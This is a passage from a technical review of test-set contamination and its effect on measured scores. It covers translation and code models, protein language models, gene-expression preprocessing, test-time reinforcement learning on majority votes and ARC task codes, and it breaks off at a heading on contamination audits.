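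Bloomz still reproduced much of the Tamil text when Tan and colleagues replaced the source sentences with versions that Llama had translated from Portuguese, even though these often differed greatly from the originals. Names may have been one of the cues for recall. Replacing all the names in a source lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points. However, the Llama control's score also fell by about 10, since the reference translations still contained the old names, so lost recall can account for only part of Bloomz's drop.

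This is not quite evidence about answer-only contamination, because Tan and colleagues trained Llama on every target sentence paired with an English source, as a translation task. Llama therefore learned to produce each sentence as a translation. The small effects that Kocyigit and colleagues measured suggest that it usually wouldn't do this with a target sentence it had only seen as ordinary text.

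The memorisation was also extreme, and newer models may not behave this way. *Cultivar* (2026) adapts FLORES sentences to other places while keeping their structure, and checks whether models insert words from the original English sentences when translating the adapted ones. Most models inserted them in less than 1% of cases. Two models, aya-expanse-8b and Seed-X-PPO-7B, scored more than 8 BLEU points lower on the adapted sentences, while other models' scores changed by two points or less. Even those two did not insert significantly more of the original words, so there was no direct evidence that they had memorised the text. They might instead be overfitted to FLORES in some other way, or handle unfamiliar names and places poorly.

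### The disagreement over unpaired contamination

Test sources and their answers often end up in separate files. Kocyigit and colleagues tested the effect of this separation by adding source and target sentences as independent examples, either in the same training batch or in different ones. Both methods raised scores more than targets alone, and the increase was larger when the sentences were in the same batch. Matched pairs in the prompt format raised scores most. The gain over targets alone was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* found no significant increase in scores from unpaired contamination in any model.

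The two experiments have little in common:

| | Kocyigit and colleagues | *Contamination Means Overestimation?* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Translation between human languages | All three programming tasks for small models, code translation for large ones |
| Models | 1B and 8B, pretrained for the study | 125M and 150M, pretrained for the study; 15.5B and 33B, as released |
| Exposure | One copy, late in training | 20 passes for small models, unknown for large ones |
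| Fine-tuning | None | Extensive for small models, none for large ones |
| Control | Same test, model without the test items | Same for small models; renamed test items for large ones |
| Test items | 9,491 before the split by language | Up to 1,000 for small models, 100 per task for large ones |
| Repetition | One training run | Five runs |

We can learn almost nothing from the small programming models here, because their fine-tuning also eliminated the effect of matched pairs. The conflict that remains is between the results for the translation models and those for the two large programming models.

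Even there, the results may be compatible. With one late copy, the 8-billion-parameter translation model gained nothing from targets alone and two BLEU points from matched pairs, on an average score of 22.5. Unpaired contamination had an effect between these two, so it probably added less than 9% to the score. For LLaMA and StarCoder, the unpaired results ranged from −7.6% to +4.65%, and the highest, for LLaMA translating Java into C#, had a p-value of 0.075. LLaMA's score varied between runs by about five points in one case, and tests with only 100 items per task could easily have missed an increase of a few percent.

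Differences between the test items would also make recall harder in code. The sentences in WMT'23 are direct translations of each other. To find unpaired functions, the researchers searched the training data for functions in different languages with the same name and similar structure, then picked suitable ones by hand. These functions do the same job but may have been written independently. A correct translation of the Java version may therefore start differently from the C# version in the training data, leaving the model without a cue to recall the rest.

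The positive result, however, is weaker than it first appears. It comes from one training run per model with a single copy of each item, and in those runs source sentences alone moved some scores by 5 or 6% in either direction. Both model sizes showed an increase, which supports the result, but Kocyigit and colleagues did not report WMT'24 scores for the unpaired models, so the increase may be partly or entirely adaptation gain. It is also unclear why adding the source sentences should help when sources alone had no effect. A model that already translates well might learn something from seeing a sentence and its translation close together, which would fit the larger effect within a batch, but nobody has tested this.

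The programming study advises that developers need not spend effort removing unpaired or partial test items from pretraining data. This advice goes further than the evidence supports, because the large models saw an unknown number of copies and the test sets were too small to rule out a modest effect. In the translation experiments, matched pairs raised scores seven times as much at 100 copies as at one, and nobody has measured the effect of unpaired items at 100. For a single copy, running WMT'24 on the existing models trained with unpaired items would show whether their higher scores are specific to the test.

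## Protein models pretrained on unlabelled test sequences

In the translation experiments, source sentences alone had no visible effect on scores. Some biologists have found that pretraining on unlabelled test sequences does raise protein models' scores, and in their field it is hard to keep them out of the pretraining data.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, mostly from an alphabet of 20. Sequencing machines produce these strings cheaply, but finding out what a protein does or how much heat it can withstand usually takes laboratory work. Databases therefore contain far more sequences than labels. *UDSMProt* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) reports 560,000 sequences in the well-annotated database Swiss-Prot and 158 million in the sparsely annotated TrEMBL.

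A protein language model learns from amino-acid sequences as BERT or GPT-2 learns from text, by predicting hidden or upcoming amino acids. It can then convert any protein into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers train a smaller model to predict labels from the embeddings of labelled proteins. The test proteins usually come from the same public databases as the pretraining data, so the language model has often trained on their sequences. Testing only on new labels doesn't prevent this. One benchmark that Strodthoff and colleagues used has training annotations from before January 2016 and test annotations from the following months, but the test sequences could have been public for years.

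### The case for ignoring the overlap

Researchers generally treat pretraining sequences as separate from test sets, according to *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025), presumably because a bare sequence seems far removed from the labels. Bernhofer and Rost defended this practice in *TMbed* (2022). TMbed predicts which parts of a protein cross a cell membrane, using embeddings from a language model whose pretraining data included every protein in the study. Bernhofer and Rost removed similar proteins from their labelled data but saw no need to adjust the pretraining, arguing that "if no experimental annotations are used, no annotations can leak".

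Bernhofer and Rost also argued that, in practice, the relevant score is the one on proteins the model has already seen, even if it would do worse on a newly discovered protein. They estimated that the pretraining data included over 490 million membrane proteins that nobody had yet studied experimentally, and that most predictions in the next five years would be for proteins the model had already seen. This resembles the reasoning behind RAFT's policy and has the same limit. An engineer who designs a new enzyme needs to know how the model does on sequences that aren't in any database. Bernhofer and Rost acknowledged that they had no data for or against their position.

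*ProteinBERT* took a similar approach, pretraining a model on sequences and annotations of function but removing the annotations of any protein at least 40% similar to a test protein.

### Gene measurements and principal components

Biologists had evidence that label-free processing can bias a score before protein language models became popular. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, studied mostly microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. The task was to sort the samples into two classes. For each preparation step, they ran cross-validation in two ways, applying the step either to all samples beforehand or to the training samples only. Their measure is

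underestimation = 1 − (error with the step applied to all samples) / (error with the step applied to training samples only)

and they set it to zero if the result is negative. These are the ranges of their overall estimates across classifiers and settings:

| Step applied to all samples | Uses labels? | Datasets | Underestimation of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the genes that differ most between classes | Yes | 4 | 27–61% |
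| Principal component analysis | No | 20 | 0–11% |
| Normalisation, two methods | No | 12 | 0–0.6% |

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the thousands of measurements with a few weighted combinations that capture as much of the variation between samples as possible. Its effect was weak on average, but for some datasets the estimated error was more than 20% too low. The two normalisation methods, which remove technical differences between samples, caused no noteworthy bias. In a smaller set of tests, keeping only the most variable genes, which is the textbook's own example, caused negligible bias.

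When there are few samples and many genes, PCA components can fit the samples used to compute them much better than they fit new ones. One of the datasets has 36 samples and 47,231 genes. If its measurements were pure noise, 35 components would reproduce all 36 samples exactly but capture less than 0.1% of the variation in a new sample. The gap is much smaller in real data, where many genes rise and fall together, but it may still be why the test error was too low. The effect was much smaller in most datasets with around 100 samples.

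These figures may include some adaptation gain, since Hornung and colleagues compared each contaminated analysis with a clean control. PCA on all samples also has more data. The clean version uses only two thirds of the samples in three-fold cross-validation but 90% in ten-fold, so any advantage from the extra data should shrink as the number of folds grows. With ten components and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the underestimation fell from 9.1% in three-fold to 3.7% in ten-fold cross-validation. It almost vanished when Hornung and colleagues left out the three datasets most sensitive to the number of folds. With two components and a simpler linear classifier, the same check still left an underestimation of 5.0% in ten-fold cross-validation, which is harder to explain by extra data.

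### Harder proteins or unseen proteins?

In *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing test proteins when protein language models are used to predict melting point, the temperature at which a protein loses its folded shape. The usual "naive" split clusters the labelled proteins by similarity, so that close relatives do not end up on both sides, but ignores the pretraining data. Their "pretraining-aware" split is designed to avoid test proteins that resemble anything in the pretraining data. Leakage distorted measured performance by an average of 11.1% relative to the pretraining-aware split, and the effect was consistent across all their melting-point experiments.

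But the two splits have different test proteins. A protein that resembles nothing in a huge sequence database is unusual. It may come from a little-studied branch of life, and the labelled training data may contain nothing like it either. A model could do worse on it for three reasons: the model was not trained on that protein, it was not trained on the protein's relatives, or the protein is hard for any method. Only the first would make the naive score optimistically biased in the sense used here.

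Strodthoff and colleagues trained one language model on a random 90% of Swiss-Prot and another on a split that kept similar sequences on the same side. The first predicted the next amino acid correctly 40.9% of the time on its held-out sequences, and the second 24.4%. Because the two models were tested on different sequences, this gap mostly shows how much easier a protein is to predict when the training data contain its relatives. There was no measurable difference in how well the two models later classified proteins.

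The mix of species could also be a cause. *Supervised Learning of Protein Melting Temperature* warns that correlations between predicted and measured melting points look too good when the data combine many species. Proteins from heat-loving microbes tend to melt at higher temperatures, so a model can get a high correlation partly by recognising what kind of organism a protein comes from. If the pretraining-aware test set covers fewer kinds of organism, the correlation will fall even if exposure has no effect.

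A predictor without pretraining can be run on both test sets to check whether the stricter one is harder. If its performance also falls by about 11%, the stricter test is probably harder. If its performance stays the same, exposure to the proteins or their relatives more likely explains the pretrained model's drop. The check isn't perfect, because a protein can be hard for one type of model and easy for another. A better design keeps the test proteins fixed and varies the pretraining data.

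### Keeping the test and changing the training data

Strodthoff and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on alignment profiles, an older type of input. For each position in a protein, a profile records which amino acids occur there in related proteins from a database. The researchers computed one set of profiles from all of Swiss-Prot, including the test proteins and their relatives, and another from only the training proteins and their relatives. They then trained the same type of network on each set to predict which reactions enzymes catalyse.

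The profiles raised accuracy from 25% to 72% on the hardest version of the task, but including the test proteins in the database made little difference. In six comparisons, accuracy rose by one percentage point in four, stayed the same in one and fell by one point in the other. Strodthoff and colleagues describe the clean profiles as always slightly worse, though their reported results show this in only four of the six comparisons. They still warn that this kind of leakage can inflate scores.

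Szymborski and Emad, in *A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models*, pretrained small protein language models on two datasets, a "strict" one that controls for leakage and a "non-strict" one that does not. The leakage measurably inflated scores for predicting whether two proteins interact, but not necessarily for tasks about single proteins, such as assigning keywords to them. If the non-strict data had simply produced a better model, the keyword scores should have improved too.

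Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, found that when researchers split protein pairs at random between training and test sets, models learn only from sequence similarity and from how many interactions each protein has. For example, if a protein has 200 recorded partners in the training data, a model can predict an interaction for every test pair that includes it and usually be right, without using any information about how proteins bind.

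Unlabelled sequences don't list a protein's interaction partners, so the leak that Szymborski and Emad measured must be less direct. Heavily studied proteins may have both many recorded interactions and many near-copies in sequence databases. A language model may represent such proteins distinctively, and a predictor could learn to treat this as a sign of many partners. That would help it predict interactions but not most keywords. This explanation is a guess, and the contrast between the two tasks doesn't confirm it.

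The leak also makes a more recent result hard to interpret. *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau* reports that models reach an accuracy of about 0.65 at best on interaction data with less leakage between training and test sets. Their advantage over guessing comes from the embeddings of ESM-2, a pretrained protein language model, regardless of the predictor's architecture. ESM-2 may have learned something real about binding, but if its pretraining included the test proteins, part of the advantage could come from that exposure. Szymborski and Emad also found that models failed to predict which human proteins interact with proteins of the COVID-19 virus. Predictors that didn't use a language model failed too, so pretraining leakage can't be the only reason that interaction scores overstate what these methods can do.

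The cleanest comparison is in *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (ICML 2026). The researchers divided a large set of proteins into training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology (shared ancestry) between them. They used these sets both for pretraining and for the later task of finding domains, which are segments that recur across many proteins. They varied only how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set, and kept the architecture, computing power and later training the same.

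The models found a substantially larger share of the domains in the test proteins when their pretraining data overlapped more with those proteins. Their training loss, their ability to predict validation sequences and their performance on the validation proteins barely changed. The test stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the increase. A general improvement in the models can't explain it either, because that would also have raised the validation results.

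A developer can't detect overlap between the pretraining data and the test proteins by watching the usual training curves. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* recommends that researchers disclose the pretraining data and search it for relatives of the test proteins where possible, although the exact contents of very large collections can be hard to reconstruct.

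### New proteins or new families

Whether the ICML result is optimistic bias depends on what counts as a fresh sample. The validation proteins have no detectable relationship to the test proteins, so the score on them measures how well the model does on new families. For a biologist who wants to annotate proteins from families the model has never seen, the score on overlapping test proteins is too high.

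Suppose the biologist wants to annotate other members of the test families. Pretraining on a test protein may improve the model's predictions for the whole family, including relatives it has not seen. For this purpose, some or all of the gain is adaptation gain. The validation set can't show this because it contains none of those relatives.

For example, suppose a model finds 60% of the domains in the test proteins when its pretraining data excludes their sequences, and 75% when the data includes them. If the second model also finds 75% of the domains in unseen members of the same families, it has learned about the families, and the test score is a fair estimate for them. If it finds only 60% in the unseen members, the entire gain is specific to the test proteins. In either case, the overlap could leave the validation score unchanged.

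*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) isolates what a model learns about protein families by comparing models pretrained with and without viral sequences. The researchers test the models on held-out proteins, from which they removed near-duplicates of the training data. If the unfiltered model predicts held-out viral sequences better, the reason can't be that it has seen those sequences or close copies. The researchers also test every model on the same 3,000 non-viral proteins to see whether filtering has changed it more generally. But this part of the study measures how well models predict sequences, a task where the sequence is itself the answer, so the results can't show how much exposure to families would help with a separate label such as function.

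### Why text might behave differently

Dubey found no consistent bias from unlabelled test text, but this may well be compatible with the ICML study's result because the two studies used different controls. Dubey's control model had trained on other texts from the same dataset. An equivalent control for proteins would be a model trained on relatives of the test proteins but not on the test proteins themselves. In the ICML study, a model without overlap had trained on neither, so its disadvantage includes everything it could have learned from the relatives. Dubey's comparison cancels out that effect.

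Unlabelled inputs may also be more useful for proteins than for film reviews, because members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor and often have the same function, even when their sequences have drifted far apart. A test protein may be too distant from any labelled protein for a model to detect the relationship directly, but the databases may contain a chain of intermediate sequences. A language model pretrained on the whole chain could learn to give the two proteins similar embeddings, and the predictor would then transfer the label from one to the other. The test protein's own sequence might be an important link if its family is small. A single film review is rarely so important, because thousands of others use the same words to praise or complain.

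Bernhofer and Rost also used their language model differently from Dubey. They left it unchanged and trained a small network on its embeddings, so any difference between the embeddings of seen and unseen proteins would pass directly to that network. Fine-tuning could have erased such a difference in Dubey's main experiments, but not in his prompting experiments, which also showed no bias.

The protein results are also mixed. Leaky alignment profiles changed enzyme scores by at most one point, and the keyword scores did not clearly rise in the experiments by Szymborski and Emad. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* found no sign of leakage from an extra training stage that teaches models about the parts of proteins. As a strict check, the researchers removed from that stage any protein with more than 30% sequence similarity and 80% overlap with a test protein. They also found that the improvement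 in predicting a function did not depend on how common the corresponding domain was in the extra training data. These checks covered only the added stage, so the original language model could still have seen the test proteins.

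## When text without labels still gives away the answer

A protein's sequence doesn't include its melting point, but many language tests don't separate input from label as clearly. The text a crawler copies may be the answer, contain it, or allow someone to work it out.

### When the text is the answer

A language-modelling benchmark is a collection of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The tester measures how much probability the model gives to each word after the words before it, usually as an average over all T words:

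loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(word | all earlier words)

A language-modelling test measures a model's next-word prediction loss on an article, the same quantity a GPT-type model minimises in pretraining. The input is the earlier words and the label is the next word, so any copy of the article in the training data contains each input with its label, and unlabelled contamination can't occur.

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem with GPT-3, which they trained in 2020. They had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left many long documents in place, and retraining would have cost too much. The training data contained nearly all the text of the four Wikipedia benchmarks they had used to test GPT-2, and of CBT, where the model has to choose the word missing from a sentence in a children's book. They reported no results for these five benchmarks and used the Penn Tree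 Bank instead, which was old enough to avoid the problem.

By the definitions used here, this was labelled contamination, and the earlier findings about copies, model size and forgetting apply to it. Such contamination doesn't always raise a score. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a passage from a novel, and GPT-3's training data included many of the passages. Yet GPT-3's accuracy on the passages with no match in that data was within half a point of its overall accuracy. The prompts presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which differs from the running text of a novel and makes simple recall harder.

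Multiple-choice tests can have the same weakness. HellaSwag gives the model the beginning of a passage and four possible endings. The right ending is the one that followed in the source, often an article from the how-to site WikiHow, and a program wrote the other three. A crawler that copies the article therefore collects the beginning and the right ending, but none of the wrong ones. Testers usually take the ending with the highest probability per word as the model's answer, so training on the article favours the right ending. Even a page that quotes only the ending could help, because the model would have been trained on the wording of one option and not of the others.

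Hiding the test labels doesn't stop other text in the training data from revealing the answers. PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, has hidden test labels, and its creators released it after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training data. But that data still included some of the web pages that people had used to write the questions.

### When the answer is in the passage

Reading comprehension is harder to classify. The input is a passage and a question, and in SQuAD the label is a phrase from the passage. A copy of the passage therefore contains the words of the answer, but not the question or any sign of which words answer it.

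OpenAI's researchers found overlaps with GPT-3's training data for more than 90% of the items in three such tests, QuAC, DROP and SQuAD 2.0. They inspected some of the matches by hand, and in each one the training data contained the passage but not the question and its answer. They concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to any specific question. They also argued that having seen the passage before hardly counts as cheating, because the test supplies it anyway.

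The first part of this argument is sound. If a passage mentions that a bridge opened in 1932, four years after its designer died, a model that trains on it stores no link between the question "When did the bridge open?" and the answer "1932". DROP often requires counting or arithmetic, so the passage may not contain the label at all. For example, the answer to "When did the designer die?" is 1928, which the passage doesn't mention.

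The second part holds only for a model that always reads the passage correctly. GPT-3 scored about 70 out of 100 on the second version of SQuAD, so it often didn't. If r is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the passage in the prompt, and k is the share of the remaining questions that it gets right only because it trained on the passage, then

gain from having seen the passage = (1 − r) · k

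With r = 0.7 and k = 0.1, the gain is three points. With r = 0.95, it is half a point, so models that read better gain less. The effect could also be negative. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, which the model should decline to answer. A model that has memorized the rest of the Wikipedia article might answer from memory and lose the point.

There is little evidence on how large k is. Jiang and colleagues found a small gain on SQuAD from its inputs alone, but this could be adaptation gain. The difference between GPT-3's scores on items with and without a match goes in one direction for QuAC and the other for DROP.

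Such a gain counts as optimistic bias if it doesn't carry over to the fresh sample. It will carry over to new questions about Wikipedia passages that the model has also seen. It won't carry over to a company's questions about its own internal documents, so the score is too high for that company's purposes. If a tester leaves out the passage to measure what the model knows, learning facts from Wikipedia is the ability under test, and it would be odd to call it contamination.

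### Working out the labels

Anyone who reads the line about Lathan and Diggs can tell that its label is "positive". A developer could therefore label all of SST-2's test sentences by hand or with a strong model, then train on the labeled sentences.

Take the earlier model that gets 85% of new film-review sentences right, and suppose that it memorises pseudo-labels for all 1,000 test sentences. If 95% of the pseudo-labels are correct, it will score 95% on the test and still 85% on a fresh sample. The earlier formula for recalled labels also applies here, with f as the share of items that have pseudo-labels and a, the pseudo-labels' accuracy, in place of p_recall:

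optimistic bias = f · (a − p_general)

Memorised pseudo-labels raise the score only if they come from a source that outperforms the model. The conditional-independence argument does not rule out this bias, because it covers only the inputs the model has seen.

Palavalli and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with GPT-3.5's answers to SQuAD questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so withholding labels now protects a test less than it did when organisers began doing it. Labels that depend on chance or on laboratory measurements are much harder to work out.

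### Training on a majority vote

A model can also produce its own pseudo-labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the unlabelled questions of the test it is about to take. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but this method doesn't use them, so it rewards answers that match the model's most frequent answer to that question.

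Suppose the model attempts a maths problem eight times, and its attempts end in 42, 42, 42, 42, 36, 36, 40 and 7. The most frequent answer, 42, becomes the pseudo-label. Each attempt that ends in 42 receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward with the average of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

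The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so attempts ending in 42 have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts ending in 42 more probable and the others less probable. The next time, perhaps five or six attempts out of eight will end in 42. Zuo and colleagues made 64 attempts per problem for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They repeated the cycle 10 to 80 times, more for smaller tests.

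The rewards are the same whether the correct answer is 42 or 36, but the model gets better at this problem if it is 42 and becomes less likely to find the right answer if it is 36.

Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation for why training can work even when many votes are wrong. If the correct answer is 40 but the vote picks a different wrong answer, the attempts that ended in 36 and 7 still correctly receive a reward of 0. They call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the initial votes of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, so all the correct rewards are zeros. There were many correct zeros because the model's answers were scattered, with the most frequent one making up only 16.6% of its attempts. The rewards therefore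 discouraged many wrong answers, but on most problems they did not single out the right one.

### Gains on mathematics tests

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, averaged over 16 attempts per question. AMC and MATH-500 are also maths tests, while GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
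|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (without extended reasoning) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is about eight problems. The gains on MATH-500 are more reliable because they are measured on 500 problems.

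Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and training on majority-vote answers produced nearly the same score. This could mean that pseudo-labels contaminate a test almost as badly as labels, but both kinds of training might also teach the model something that would help equally on new problems.

One such lesson may be to finish an answer. When Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. The model probably knew enough mathematics to solve more of the easiest problems, since it did better on harder ones. It may have rambled until it reached the token limit, or failed to state its answer in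 a form that the grading program recognised.

### Problems seen in training and new ones

After training on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved substantially on all the others that Zuo and colleagues tested. Some of the gain must therefore be adaptation gain. A stronger check uses new problems from the same source as the training benchmark.

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, ran this check with a restricted version of the method. They left the 7 billion or so original parameters of each model unchanged and trained about 100,000 added ones on MATH-500. They then tested the trained models on 4,500 other problems from the MATH collection:

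| Model | MATH-500 (seen) | Gain | Unseen problems | Gain | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 → 76.7 | 30.8 | 46.3 → 70.9 | 24.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 → 79.5 | 23.5 | 52.5 → 75.4 | 22.9 | 0.6 |

The last column estimates optimistic bias. The estimate is close to zero for the maths model and about six points, a fifth of the gain, for the general model. With 500 problems, chance alone would typically shift this estimate by two or three points, so the six points are suggestive but not conclusive. Most of the improvement is clearly adaptation gain. Training all the parameters might increase the bias, since the models would have more room to store answers to individual problems, but Vakada and colleagues tested only the restricted version on unseen problems.

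They compared pseudo-labels with true labels in both versions. When they trained all the parameters, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% on MATH-500 with pseudo-labels and 87.9% with true labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 83.8% and 85.1%. They suggest that the maths model's votes were already close to the true labels. So if a model is good enough at the task, withholding the labels makes little difference to the score it can reach by training on the test.

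Other experiments help explain why so much of the gain carries over. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes majority-vote training as sharpening, in which a model becomes more certain of answers it already prefers. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a complete round of training would raise it to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, p would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 and then to 0.88. In practice each update goes only part of the way, but if the majority answer stays the same, p approaches 1.

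This can raise a score without any new knowledge. Suppose the correct answer is the model's most common answer on 60% of a test's problems, and 60% of its attempts on those problems are correct. On the other 40%, a wrong answer is most common, and 20% of attempts are correct. The initial score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%. Once the model always gives what was its most common answer, it scores 60%. If it has only settled on answers to these particular problems, the extra 16 points are optimistic bias. They are adaptation gain if the model has become more decisive in general, in which case it will gain about as much on new problems.

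If training only taught the model to repeat the answers that won the first vote, its score could never exceed that vote's accuracy. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up more than 20 points above that accuracy, so training on some problems must also have changed the votes on others.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested such transfer directly by training a small model on its own votes for 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the model's votes on these problems was correct, but its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had gone up. Correct pseudo-labels can't have caused this improvement, since there were hardly any.

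The same researchers found that majority-vote training on larger sets eventually failed. With 128 problems or fewer, performance remained stable for 600 steps. With 512 or more, the model learned to give the same wrong answers consistently. They suspect that a small set leads the model to overfit locally, changing its answers to those problems while leaving its general behaviour mostly intact. Benchmarks are often small, so test-time training on them is fairly safe from this failure, but local overfitting could also produce a bias specific to the seen problems.

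### When the vote is wrong

The reliability of a vote depends on how far the correct answer is ahead. Let Δ be its probability minus that of the most probable wrong answer. Vakada and colleagues show that if Δ is positive and there are K possible answers, a vote among G independent attempts is wrong with probability at most

(K − 1) · exp(−GΔ²/2)

For four possible answers, 64 attempts and Δ = 0.5, this is 0.1%. If Δ is negative, more attempts make a wrong vote more likely. A stronger model has a positive Δ on more questions, but without labels no one can tell which ones. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal framework for when such pseudo-labels are reliable.

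*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer wins the vote, becomes more popular because it is rewarded, and then wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper proposes checking answers with an external tool. This can break the cycle, but it also makes the pseudo-labels more accurate, and so closer to true labels.

Majority-vote training yields small gains where a model knows little to begin with. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on the logic puzzles of SynLogic. The method can also fail with more capable models. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-9B on tests of social understanding, where some scores rose and others fell below their level before the training. On one test with free-form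 answers, performance collapsed, more severely with 16 attempts per question than with four. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so the vote probably had few matching answers to count.

Training on votes can also teach a model the answer patterns of a particular test. After Vakada and colleagues trained a vision-language model on MathVista, it answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people in a picture. This habit added only one correct answer overall. On an audio test, however, one type of question, counting speech sounds, accounted for roughly two thirds of the gain. The same improvement would appear on a fresh sample with the same mix of questions, so it is adaptation gain, but it is weak evidence of a wider ability to understand audio.

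### Learning a puzzle from its demonstrations

Inputs can also contain labelled examples, as they do in the ARC benchmarks. Each ARC task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, where the second grid results from applying a hidden rule to the first. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The demonstration pairs are part of the input, and people who attempt the task see them too. But each pair includes a correct output for the same rule, so a developer can use it as a labelled training example.

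*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network of 27 million parameters that learns in this way. The researchers trained it from scratch on the demonstration pairs of the test tasks and on complete tasks from elsewhere, but withheld the test outputs. They list the test inputs among their starting data, but the network trains on pairs of inputs and outputs, so it would learn nothing from an input alone. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), which follows the protocol of these earlier models, states that training doesn't use the test input.

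HRM scored 41% on the public test tasks of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that most of this score came from training on the test tasks' own demonstrations. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those demonstrations alone, without the 560 other tasks.

At test time, the network receives the new grid and a code that identifies the task, but not the demonstrations. During training, it has learned to associate that code with a rule. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a smaller successor, TRM, depends on the code. On the same grids, TRM solved 40% of the tasks with the correct codes and none with blank or random codes.

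ARC Prize argues that this involves no data leakage, because the model never trains on the test pairs. HRM's score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks, which aren't available online, supports that claim. The score is nine points below the public one, but the drop could be due to chance or a difference in difficulty. If HRM had overfitted to the public tasks, ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10% or less. But ARC Prize trained HRM on the hidden tasks' demonstrations before testing it, so the 32% measures the whole procedure, including new training for each set of tasks.

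The public score has little or no optimistic bias as a measure of that procedure. As a measure of the finished network, it is almost entirely bias, because the network can't solve tasks whose codes it hasn't trained on. The network has stored a rule for each test task, learned from true labels for other grids, so the exposure counts as partly labelled. Anyone who quotes such a score should say whether it describes the network or the procedure.

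Large language models usually read the demonstrations in the prompt, so they don't need task codes, but they may still have trained on public ARC tasks. In a review of its 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers 3 and 6 in a grid as green and magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many ARC tasks. It believes that such exposure also helps models on the private tasks, which are too similar to the public ones, but it can't tell how much. Comparing public and private scores wouldn't reveal this gain, because it would be the same on both.

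## What contamination audits can say about labels

ARC Prize had to infer from a stray mention of colours that a model had trained on ARC tasks. Developers can instead search their own training data for test items and check whether the model scored higher on those items than on the rest. This kind of contamination audit takes much less compute than an experiment that deliberately inserts test items, because it needs no extra training. But the auditors don't control which items the model saw, or whether it saw the answers too.

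Many audits resemble OpenAI's 2020 audit of GPT-3. OpenAI flagged a test item if it shared even one run of consecutive words with any training document. For most benchmarks, the run had to be 8 to 13 words long. The remaining items formed the clean subset. OpenAI then compared GPT-3's score on the clean subset with its score on the whole benchmark. A lower score on the clean subset suggests that contamination inflated the result.

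### A match on the question alone

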